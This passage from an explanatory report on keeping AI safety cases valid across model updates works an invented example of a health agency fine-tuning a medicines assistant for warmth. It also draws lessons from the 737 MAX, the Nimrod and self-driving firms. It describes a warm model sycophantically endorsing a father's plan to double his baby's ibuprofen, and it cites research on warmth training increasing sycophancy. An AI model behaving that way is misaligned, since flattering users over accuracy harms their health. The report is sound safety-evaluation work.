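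- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On light benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible error. The developer may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
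- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not have to get independent external evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months. Either way, it must still do its own assessment of the model.

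These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's reasoning for omitting the self-improvement tests in August, although OpenAI was applying its own framework and not this part of the Code. OpenAI cited similar general ability, whereas the Code's conditions also include benchmarks specific to the risk. A short test of research skills would have come much closer to meeting them.

The Code also has weak points. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. If a reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to keep using a model that has lost its main justification, although the Code separately requires action when a risk becomes unacceptable. Major upgrades will rarely qualify for the exemption because their scores are supposed to go up,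 so it is better suited to smaller models and modest revisions.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

For some small neural networks, software can prove a safety property for every input in a given range instead of testing a sample. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands, but researchers have found ways to avoid redoing the proof from scratch.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that records, for each layer, a set containing every value the layer can produce. The last set lies inside the range of safe outputs. After fine-tuning, software checks whether the new weights still map every value in each set into the next set. If every check succeeds, the old sets prove that the new network's outputs also stay in the safe range. Each check involves only one layer, and all the checks can run at the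 same time.

The method works because the recorded sets are usually larger than they need to be. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the proof allows a value inside the network to reach 12. When they widen the range of inputs slightly, a rough calculation gives a new maximum of 12.4, which would break the proof. An exact calculation for the same small part of the network gives 6.2, so the proof still holds.

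A test of the method used a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. Across four updates, rechecking took 4 to 38 percent as long as the original proof, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. When the network stayed the same and only the range of inputs grew, it took as little as 0.16 percent as long. In the worst case, nothing can be reused and the whole network needs a new proof.

The proof covered only part of the car's network. Verification tools could not handle the early layers that process the image, so Cheng and Yan left those layers out and kept their weights fixed during fine-tuning. The guarantee therefore applies to the values that the early layers output, and does not establish that those layers interpret the image of the road correctly.

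*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to plan for updates by proving the property for a whole interval of weights, which gives the reuse argument an exact margin. Suppose a network consists of a single weight of 2, multiplied by an input between 0 and 1, and the output must stay below 3. A proof that covers every weight from 1.5 to 2.5 still holds after any update within that interval, because the output can't exceed 2.5. Extending the interval to 3.5 would cover larger updates, but the output could then reach 3.5 and the proof would fail.

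*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, IVAN, that reuses the search for a proof instead of its result. A verifier that can't settle a question in one step splits the question into cases, and much of the skill is in choosing good splits. IVAN keeps the splits that helped on the old network and starts from them on the new one. In a small worked example, this cuts the number of calculations from nine to three. The average speedup was 2.4 times for networks that classify small images and 3.8 times for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, and the best case was 43 times.

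IVAN proves the property again for the new network, so a bad split slows the proof but can't produce a false guarantee. If the update has made the property false, the tool can find an input that violates it. The saved splits refer to particular units in the network, so both versions must have the same architecture.

None of this extends to the pharmacy's chatbot. Tools struggled with the image layers of a model car, and a language model with billions of weights is far too large for them. The pharmacy would also have to define "overdose advice" as a precise set of outputs, covering every way of expressing a dose in English, before it could prove anything.

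The pharmacy can still apply IVAN's idea of reusing the work that led to a result. The toxicologists who spent three weeks on checkpoint 14 presumably learned which approaches came closest to succeeding. Trying the best fifty of those on checkpoint 15 might take a day and would give the pharmacy new evidence about the model its customers use.

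## Work one update through from start to finish

The report has described the pharmacy's update in pieces, so this section works through a second invented case from start to finish. A health agency runs a public medicines assistant that handles about 500 conversations an hour. Users complain that it sounds cold, so the agency fine-tunes the model on conversations that editors rewrote in a warmer tone. In the same month, a supplier retires the judge model that graded the agency's tests, and the agency switches to a newer one. (*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, also lost access to one judge version partway through.) The public keeps using the old model while the agency examines the warm one.

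The trace table lists every element of the argument.

| Element | What it states | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for the public | Everything below |
| Strategy | The model seldom errs and the filter stops nine in ten of its errors, so fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations end in dangerous dosing advice | The dosing and filter claims |
| Context | The public asks the same mix of questions as last year | Usage records |
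| Dosing claim | Before filtering, the model gives dangerous dosing advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | Weights, system prompt, mix of questions |
| Dosing test | No failures in 4,000 simulated conversations | Old weights, old judge, conversation set |
| Refusal claim | The model refuses the 40 requests on a published list | Weights, system prompt, the list |
| Refusal test | The model refused all 40 in 25 wordings each | Old weights, old judge |
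| Filter claim | The output filter blocks at least 90 percent of dangerous dosing answers | Filter, the model's phrasing |
| Filter test | The filter blocked 285 of 300 dangerous answers | Filter, old model's outputs |
| Escalation claim | A pharmacist replies within five minutes | Staffing, chat software, number of requests |
| Escalation drill | Pharmacists met the target at up to 60 requests an hour | Same as the claim |

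Ordinary software calls a pharmacist when a user presses a button or the filter blocks an answer. If the model decided when to call one, the escalation claim would depend on the weights too.

### The challenges and the verdicts

The new weights challenge every claim about what the model writes. The new judge challenges the two tests that the old judge graded. A third challenge may follow after release, because a warmer assistant could attract more people or different questions.

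There is good reason to doubt the change description's prediction of "the same advice in warmer words". In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on answers that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. Errors on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The average rise across all their tests was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold rewrites did not raise errors comparably, which suggests that the warmth was responsible. Exam questions are harder than most questions about doses, so these figures can't predict the agency's error rate, but they are a reason to test the updated model's accuracy, including when users express sadness.

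| Element | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Recheck | Three of the four claims beneath it are in doubt |
| Strategy | Recheck | One fine-tuning could raise the model's errors and the filter's misses together |
| Context | Recheck | The new tone may change who uses the assistant |
| Dosing claim | Recheck | Warmth training has made other models less accurate |
| Dosing test | Revise | It describes the old model, and the old judge graded it |
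| Refusal claim | Recheck | Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, although they held up in the warmth study |
| Refusal test | Revise | Same as the dosing test |
| Filter claim | Recheck | The filter has never seen the warm model's phrasing |
| Filter test | Revise | Its 300 answers came from the old model |
| Escalation claim | Reuse | It holds while requests stay at or below 60 an hour |
| Escalation drill | Reuse | Neither the staff nor the chat software has changed |

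### What a clean test can show

If a test of n independent conversations finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, this is close to 3 ÷ n. Specialists in drug safety call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. With one failure, the equation becomes

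(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and the bound is about 4.74 ÷ n.

| Conversations | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.075% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 0.10% |

The first row is the old model's clean test, which supports the 0.1 percent limit with some room to spare. The agency begins by running 1,000 conversations with the warm model and finds no failures, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate three times the limit. The agency needs about 3,000 clean conversations to restore the claim.

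It can run 2,000 more conversations. Looking at the results after the first 1,000 does no harm here, because the model passes only if all 3,000 are clean, so it couldn't have passed at that point.

The formulas assume independent trials, which is doubtful for the refusal test. The warm model also refuses all 1,000 requests, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate. But if the 25 wordings of each request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 40 trials than 1,000, and the bound is about 7 percent. The agency can say that the model refused every request on the list, but not that it would refuse 99.7 percent of similar requests.

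The mix of conversations matters as well. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give an approximate bound for a clean test when real use differs from the tested mix:

bound = 3 × the largest value of (a group's share of real use ÷ the number of tests in that group).

In their example, 3,000 clean tests include only six from one group. If that group's share of real use grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent, the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent.

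Suppose 60 of the agency's 3,000 conversations involve a distressed user. If the warm tone raised the share of such users among the public from 2 to 6 percent, the bound would triple to 0.3 percent. The agency therefore increases the number of these conversations to 180 of the 3,000 before testing. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study made the most additional errors with distressed users.

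Tests of this kind can't settle questions about very rare harms with any practical number of trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a limit of 100,000 trials. For any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials with no harm can't halve the odds that the true rate is that high rather than half as high. To rule out a fatal error in one conversation in a million, the agency would need other evidence, such as software that makes certain doses impossible to display.

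### Regrade the old conversations

The agency kept the transcripts of all 4,000 old conversations, so the new judge can grade them. It flags nine. Two pharmacists read those nine and find no dangerous advice, so the old result stands.

If the pharmacists had confirmed even one, the bound for the old model would have been 0.12 percent, which is over the limit. The claim about the assistant now in public use would then have lost its support, whether or not the agency released an update.

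So far the agency knows that the new judge raises false alarms, but not whether it catches real errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The pharmacists therefore put a dangerous dose into 100 transcripts, half in the old tone and half in the new. The judge catches all 100. By the exact formula, it misses at most about 3 percent of such errors, so the agency would need about 3,100 conversations instead of 3,000.

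A newer judge is not always a better one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that one updated judge gave 93 percent of a set of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. They suggest diagnosing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it:

- If it no longer separates good from bad, don't use it.
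- If it ranks the examples in a different order, use it to score everything again.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjust the scores.

The agency's judge passes the first check. It gives only a yes or no, and pharmacists read every yes, so its extra strictness only adds some reading time for them.

### Retest the filter that nobody changed

As with the pharmacy's filter, repeating the old test would only reproduce the old score, because its 300 answers came from the old model. Pharmacists had made that test by changing the doses in ordinary answers to dangerous ones. They now do the same with 300 answers from the warm model, and the filter blocks only 231, or 77 percent. The warm model tends to reassure people first and then mention "a couple of spoonfuls" mid-sentence, where the filter often misses it.

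Filters that use language models have a similar weakness. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that even leading ones give inconsistent scores to sentences with the same meaning.

An update can also make a filter block too much. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied filters that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In the worst case, an unchanged filter's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 15 percent after a model update, although the filter could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts fixed the false alarm rate. At 500 conversations an hour, such a rise would send the agency's pharmacists about 70 more cases an hour, so the filter's failure would have made escalation fail too.

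### One failure in 3,000

In conversation 2,140, a tearful father says he thinks he can double his baby's ibuprofen because the fever is so high. The model replies that he knows his child best. The other 2,999 conversations contain no failures, but the upper bound on the failure rate is now 0.16 percent, so the dosing claim fails.

Somebody points out that one failure in 4,750 conversations would meet the limit, so the agency needs only 1,750 more conversations without a failure. The arithmetic is correct for a test planned from the start to have 4,750 conversations. This test was planned to be shorter, and extending it after a failure gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

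Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the model should not pass. It has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. It also has a 15 percent chance of failing exactly once, and then a 17 percent chance of completing another 1,750 without a failure. This second route adds 2.6 percentage points, raising the chance of wrongly passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. If the agency were also willing to extend the test to 6,300 conversations after a second failure, the chance would be about 9.4 percent.

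Adding a little data to a nearly significant result raises the false positive rate only slightly, but adding data without a limit can raise it a lot. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, simulated experiments with no real effect. When researchers added data only to nearly significant results, and only up to a fixed maximum, the false positive rate rose from 5 to about 6 percent. When they kept adding data until the result was significant or they reached 1,000 subjects per group, it rose to 43 percent.

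Restarting the test from zero is no better. Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that any system will eventually pass if people keep repeating the same test. A model that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations will more likely than not pass at least one of 14 tests.

The agency could have planned for a failure. For example, it could have decided in advance to run 3,500 conversations and pass the model if it had no failures. If there was one failure, the agency would run exactly 1,700 more conversations and pass the model only if it had no failures in those. A model at the limit would then wrongly pass 4.9 percent of the time. This plan starts with 500 more conversations than the single test of 3,000, but it gives good models a better chance of passing. A model that fails once in 5,000 conversations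 has a 74 percent chance of passing, compared with 55 percent under the single test.

Inspectors have long worked this way. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) requires them to check 34 items from a lot of 401 to 10,000. They accept the lot if they find no defects, reject it if they find four or more, and otherwise check 34 more items.

Some methods let testers stop whenever the evidence is good enough, but they need care when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever testing stops. It would require about 3.4 million clean conversations for the agency's limit, because the formula does not account for the low variance of rare events. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that requires five times as much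 precision when the measured rate is below 1 percent. Even with that adjustment, the precision used in the paper's experiments would leave an interval one percentage point wide, ten times the agency's limit, so the agency would have to set a much stricter target.

Statisticians disagree about whether the testers' intentions should matter. Littlewood and Wright use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. Under this method, only the total numbers of tests and failures matter, not when the failures occur. For a nuclear shutdown system that had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, with 99 percent confidence, they require 4,602 tests with no failures, 6,635 with one, or 8,402 with two. Engineers can calculate these numbers before testing starts, which removes the temptation to bargain over them. But the numbers depend on the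 prior belief, which in this case was that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely.

Their method also assumes that fixing a fault doesn't introduce another, but retraining a language model could easily do so. The 2,999 clean conversations should therefore not count in favor of a retrained warm model, though the failure is still a reason to test it harder.

### Compare the repairs

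The warm model has now failed on both dosing and the filter. The pharmacists currently take about 30 requests an hour, and the drill covers up to 60.

| Repair | What it would achieve | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim to "fewer than 1 in 600" | The 3,000 conversations support it | With a filter that stops 77 percent of errors, up to 1 conversation in about 2,600 could end in dangerous advice, against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
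| Restrict use by sending questions about children to pharmacists | Removes the kind of conversation that failed | Adds 50 requests an hour, for a total of 80 |
| Gather more evidence | Might show that the failure was very unusual | The filter still misses 23 percent of errors, and the first failure still counts |
| Strengthen the filter by training it on the warm phrasing | Blocks 95 percent again in a trial | False alarms rise from 1 to 8 percent, adding 35 requests an hour, for a total of 65; the dosing claim still fails |
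| Roll back to the old model | Restores the system that the old tests describe | Users still find it cold |

If the agency restricted use to exclude conversations about children, 300 test conversations would drop out. The remaining 2,700 had no failures, but they give a bound of 0.11 percent, which is still above the limit. The agency would also have drawn the boundary after seeing where the failure was. This makes the result look better than it should, much as extending the test does, so the restricted version would need a fresh test.

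The agency chooses to roll back. Every other repair would reduce the safety margin or take up some of the pharmacists' time to keep a friendlier tone. That might be worthwhile for an update that fixed a serious fault, but not for this one. The warm model never reached the public, so rolling back means withdrawing the update and leaving the old model in place.

Even this has side effects to check. The weights, system prompt and filter all have the same hashes as in the old tests, so those results apply again. The judge can't go back, however. Somebody looks it up in the trace record and finds two loose ends:

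- Nobody has regraded the refusal test. The new judge flags 14 of the 1,000 old answers, and staff confirm that all 14 are proper refusals.
- The agency also uses the judge to grade 2,000 live conversations a week, with an alert at three flags. The safety argument never cites this check, so it has no row in the table of verdicts. At nine false alarms per 4,000 conversations, the new judge would set off the alert most weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The agency changes the alert to count only flags that a pharmacist confirms.

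The agency can try again with different training data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' answers, though they leave open whether this would work. They also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, which generally did less damage than fine-tuning but still caused some.

### What the reviewer should see

Someone outside the team should be able to reconstruct the decision from a change record like this one.

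| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Hashes of the old and warm weights and of the training data; versions of both judges; system prompt, filter and staffing unchanged |
| Prediction | "The same advice in warmer words", contradicted by conversation 2,140 |
| Verdicts | All 11 elements, each with a reason and the name of the person who decided |
| Test plan | Dated before the first conversation: pass only with no failures in 3,000 |
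| Results | Dosing, 1 failure in 3,000; refusals, 1,000 of 1,000; filter, 231 of 300; all transcripts kept |
| Judge | 9 flags in 4,000 old conversations, none confirmed; 100 of 100 planted errors caught |
| Repairs | The five options, with the load each would put on pharmacists |
| Decision | Withdraw the update and keep the old model; who decided, and any objections |
| Reopen if | Requests to pharmacists exceed 60 an hour, the mix of questions shifts, or the judge's supplier changes its version |

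A reviewer can spot many poor analyses without repeating any tests. These signs should prompt questions:

- The table of verdicts has fewer rows than the argument has elements.
- The reason for reusing the filter test is that nobody changed the filter.
- The report gives a percentage, such as "100 percent safe", without the number of conversations.
- The test stopped at an odd total, such as 4,750, and no plan from before the failure mentions that number.
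- A score from the new judge appears beside one from the old judge, and nobody regraded anything.
- The team dismissed a failure as an unusual case after reading it.
- The record contains no failed or abandoned runs, even though the team tried several versions.
- A reused result has no condition that would end its reuse.

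## Learn from industries that maintain safety cases

Few real teams have trace records as complete as the health agency's. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of engineers, managers and safety assessors about how they work out what a change does to their safety evidence. The researchers ran it from November 2013 to January 2014 and recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists. They received 97 usable responses covering 28 countries, 47 safety standards and 16 industries, of which aerospace was the most common. The respondents were volunteers, so they may take this work more seriously than most of their colleagues.

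### Which items change, and who finds the effects

The table shows seven of the 14 kinds of artifact the survey covered. The first two columns of figures give the share of respondents who had seen the effect in most or all of their projects. "Fully manual" means people find the effects of a change to that artifact by reading documents and asking colleagues.

| Artifact | Changes to it trigger an impact analysis | Other changes affect it | Analysis is fully manual |
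|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 62% | 45% | 40% |
| Source code | 54% | 49% | 32% |
| Safety analyses | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Test specifications | 52% | 49% | 39% |
| Results of manual reviews and checks | 41% | 51% | 56% |
| Safety cases | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 36% | 30% | 68% |

Assumptions had the least software support of all 14 kinds. De la Vara and colleagues find this worrying because poor handling of changed assumptions contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The pharmacy's belief that its chatbot writes doses in milligrams is the same kind of assumption.

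They also suspect that many practitioners neglect their safety cases. A safety case can refer to hundreds of other documents, yet 29 percent of respondents said that changes had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects. But this evidence is indirect. Nearly half the respondents saw safety cases affected in most or all projects, about the same share as for source code, and some teams may write the safety case only after most changes are made.

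The most common complaint was a lack of adequate tools, which half the respondents reported in most or all projects. They named 98 different tools, and many relied on Word, Excel or software their own company had written. In most or all projects, 38 percent had problems with trace links that were too coarse, and 16 percent with links that were too detailed. More experienced respondents reported these problems almost as often as newer ones, so experience alone does not seem to solve them.

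Most of this experience comes from before release. In most or all of their projects, about half the respondents had analyzed changes to a new system during development, but only 23 percent had analyzed changes during maintenance. AI developers who update a live product every few weeks are therefore doing the kind of analysis these engineers did less often.

### What the work takes

Surveys contain little information about how long an analysis takes. For *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. The system they work on dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before developers commit a change, they answer twelve questions on a form, such as which documents need editing and which tests to run. The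 completed forms become part of the safety case that the company shows to an outside assessor.

The often-quoted figure of 50 to 100 hours per engineer per year comes from this paper, which assumes one analysis a week at one to two hours each. The figure may be too low, because seven of the twelve averages the engineers gave were four hours or more. At four to six hours a week, the total would be 200 to 300 hours a year. But one senior engineer thought a typical developer analyzes only about 20 bug fixes a year, which would take 80 hours at four hours each. The paper's rule of thumb that the analysis takes about 10 percent of the time needed to resolve an issue may be more useful for planning.

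The engineers had trouble deciding which requirements, documents and tests a change affected, especially tests that it affected indirectly. None of them named effects on code as a major difficulty. One developer explained that developers find it hard to keep up with the requirements because they don't work with them continuously. AI developers' hardest questions are also about claims and tests, so they can expect limited help from the tools of software engineering, where most research has concentrated on code.

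Motivation was the most common general problem. One engineer had seen newcomers fill in the form just to move an issue through the process. Another said he had no way to tell whether his own answers were right. A junior developer suggested having colleagues review each analysis, as they already did for code. The health agency requires a reason for every verdict, but that rule would have the same weakness if nobody read the reasons.

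Borg and colleagues also looked for a way to measure whether a new tool helps. They calculated the time between a developer receiving an issue and submitting the first analysis, but no engineer thought this time reflected the work involved. They also counted later edits to each analysis, but many of those only corrected typing errors. A single researcher conducted and coded all the interviews, and they covered only one company, so other workplaces may differ.

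A related interview study, *Software Engineers’ Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017), found that some engineers do not consider trace links particularly useful and prefer flexible help to a formal procedure. The study recommends tools that let people search and browse as well as follow links. Such tools would suit AI developers, since trace links do little to narrow the search after retraining.

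### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

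*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) describes how Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then modified it during development to work at low speeds as well. The change took MCAS from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The international reviewers, whom the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought in, found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions or consistently updated its hazard assessments to match.

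The unexamined link was between the conditions in which MCAS could act and the assessment of what would happen if it acted wrongly, which depended on how quickly pilots would recognize the problem and respond. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the government's inspector general found that the safety assessment Boeing submitted omitted key assumptions about pilots' reactions. FAA test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that MCAS would now also work at lower speeds in normal flight, but few others at the agency did.

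If a trace link had connected the operating range of MCAS to its hazard assessment, the assessment would have been marked "recheck" when the range grew. Engineers could then have done the recheck in a flight simulator by feeding MCAS a false sensor reading at low speed, setting off the other alarms that the same fault would cause, and watching what an unprepared crew did.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, yet it led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer needs to reassess only the parts of an aircraft that it changed and the parts that those changes affect. The rule therefore relies on the locality assumption. The international reviewers judged that it worked for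 separate, self-contained changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human behavior.

The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it. An AI developer faces the same danger when it decides that an update is too similar to its predecessor to need new tests, as OpenAI did in August 2026 for tests of AI self-improvement.

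The reviewers recommended that manufacturers evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew, with a thoroughness proportionate to the change's impact. But someone has to estimate that impact before deciding how thorough the evaluation should be, and with MCAS the estimate was wrong. Even changes that look small therefore need a brief check of the whole system first.

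Boeing later made two fixes, one for each gap. According to the FAA, as quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document, the redesigned MCAS uses both of the aircraft's sensors and has safeguards against false readings. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a document in which Boeing explained how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for each system fit together, and how a separate analysis, working up from individual failures, checks them. Using both approaches gives engineers a second chance to find a hazard that one of them missed.

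### The RAF Nimrod

The loss of Nimrod XV230, a British patrol aircraft, involved several changes made years apart, whereas MCAS was a single function that had expanded beyond what its assessment covered. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the official inquiry he led, concluded that fuel had probably escaped into a compartment and ignited on a very hot air duct.

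Three design decisions over about 20 years combined to create the danger. The original Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air between the engines. Engineers later added a cooling system that drew on the same hot air, so parts of the ducting stayed hot for long periods in flight. They then fitted equipment for refueling in the air, which created a new way for fuel to overflow near the duct.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, after all three changes, but still failed to identify the danger. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case seemed like paperwork.

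Nobody had properly examined the link between the fuel system and the hot duct beside it. Engineers could have found it by inspecting the compartment carefully and listing every possible source of fuel and every surface hot enough to ignite it. A diagram showing only which systems exchange data or power might have omitted the connection, because the two systems interacted only when fuel leaked. AI products have similar hidden connections. For example, a memory feature might share no code with a filter but still bring back an old answer that the filter never checked.

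### Self-driving vehicles with frequent releases

Companies that operate self-driving vehicles must also keep their safety cases current, but their software changes much more often than an airliner's design. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, decides whether to approve a release. Waymo reviews every candidate against twelve criteria. Four concern system hazards, cybersecurity, testing against requirements, and the possible severity of known bugs. The table describes the other eight.

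| Criterion | What Waymo checks for each release |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the software handles conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of good human driving |
| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Blocked traffic | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
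| Traffic rules | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Results from all the criteria that involve them, plus a closer look at notable events |
| Severe crashes | Performance in foreseeable high-injury scenarios, and how often new scenarios still turn up |
| Open risks | Whether managers have reviewed and approved each serious remaining risk, and whether teams are resolving them on time |
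| Live operation | Whether monitoring has revealed a new source of harm |

Waymo combines tests of the new release with data from earlier approved versions that it still considers relevant to the new release's behavior. How much it relies on each can depend on how much the system has changed. It sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation so that it can't lower them in response to a disappointing result. For a major hardware change, such as new sensors, it may add reviews.

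Approval also covers how to release the software. Waymo's safety board can limit the total mileage, spread it unevenly between cities, leave out difficult conditions such as dense fog, and release the software to a few cars first. Staff then compare what happens on the road with the predictions behind the approval.

No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although individual events have blocked releases in the past. This lets the board use its judgment, but good results elsewhere could outweigh a bad one. Favarò and colleagues do not publish Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the process is.

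Waymo's safety case mainly argues that this process, if applied consistently, will produce acceptably safe releases. Most of the argument can therefore stay the same from one release to the next while the results change. The safety case was written by a team independent of the people who developed and run the process, to reduce the risk that people would look only for evidence supporting their own methods. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had also audited its safety case program.

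Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, ties the argument more closely to each release. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) sets a goal of a complete safety case for every product release to public roads, including the conditions in which the truck will operate. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence. If the software fails a requirement, the team can fix or reduce the risk, or the company's Safety Review Board can accept it. A complete safety case may therefore contain known risks, so readers should ask which ones the board accepted and why.

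Aurora's trucks learn much of their driving from expert drivers, but they must follow fixed rules such as stopping at red lights. Claims about these rules should be more likely to remain true after retraining than claims about the learned behavior. However, the truck still has to recognize the red light, and its perception system also uses machine learning.

For an AI product that changes every few weeks, Waymo's arrangement looks easier to maintain, because nobody has to rewrite the main argument each time. Its weakness is that a good process can still approve a bad release. The pharmacy could write one lasting argument for its release process and attach a short record to each update, listing the results, the reused evidence and any accepted risks.

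### What AI developers can copy

An AI developer can name an owner for each claim, set targets before testing and have a separate team write the argument, since none of these practices is specific to vehicles. The 737 MAX and the Nimrod also support assessing the whole product, including the people who use and supervise it, after combining all the changes.

Limiting the first release is especially useful when tests can't rule out a rare problem. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot handles 20,000 dosing conversations a week and an update raises its rate of overdose advice to 5 in 1,000. A full release would produce about 100 dangerous answers in the first week, before filtering. Capping the new version at 1,000 conversations would reduce that to about five. The cap helps only if someone examines those conversations before lifting it.

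Waymo's way of introducing new measures would also work well for AI developers. A new measure usually starts as extra information for reviewers and becomes a formal criterion once they trust it. Even a rough measure of sycophancy would have let OpenAI factor the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update into its decision, and the company could have refined the measure later.

### What depends on slower change or outside pressure

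The effort figures from these industries don't apply to retrained AI systems. An engineer can analyze a change to a control system in a few hours because most changes affect a small part of it. After retraining, repeating evaluations takes the most effort, so the hours spent tracing links are a poor estimate of the total.

Waymo can compare releases because the task is stable. The software changes, but collisions per million miles mean much the same from one year to the next, and people can compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. A general-purpose chatbot has no single measure like this, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. A narrow product such as the pharmacy's chatbot is closer to Waymo's case, since the pharmacy can count dangerous answers per 1,000 dosing questions.

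Failures are also easier to notice on the road. A collision leaves damage and usually a report, while a customer who takes too much medicine at home may never tell the pharmacy, or may not connect the mistake with the chatbot. A lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a lack of crashes, and an AI developer has to look for failures in samples of real conversations.

Aviation also has a regulator that can stop operations, as the FAA did three days after the second 737 MAX crash. Self-driving companies have partly substituted audits they arrange themselves. Aurora hired the safety firm Edge Case in early 2026 to review the structure and claims of its safety case. Torc, another self-driving company, requires a third party's endorsement before it deploys without a driver. That gives the reviewer some power to delay a launch, although Torc made the rule and could change it.

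An outside reviewer is of limited use if the developer decides which changes deserve attention, as Boeing did with MCAS. A reviewer of AI updates should see the full list of changes and choose some that the developer called minor to examine.
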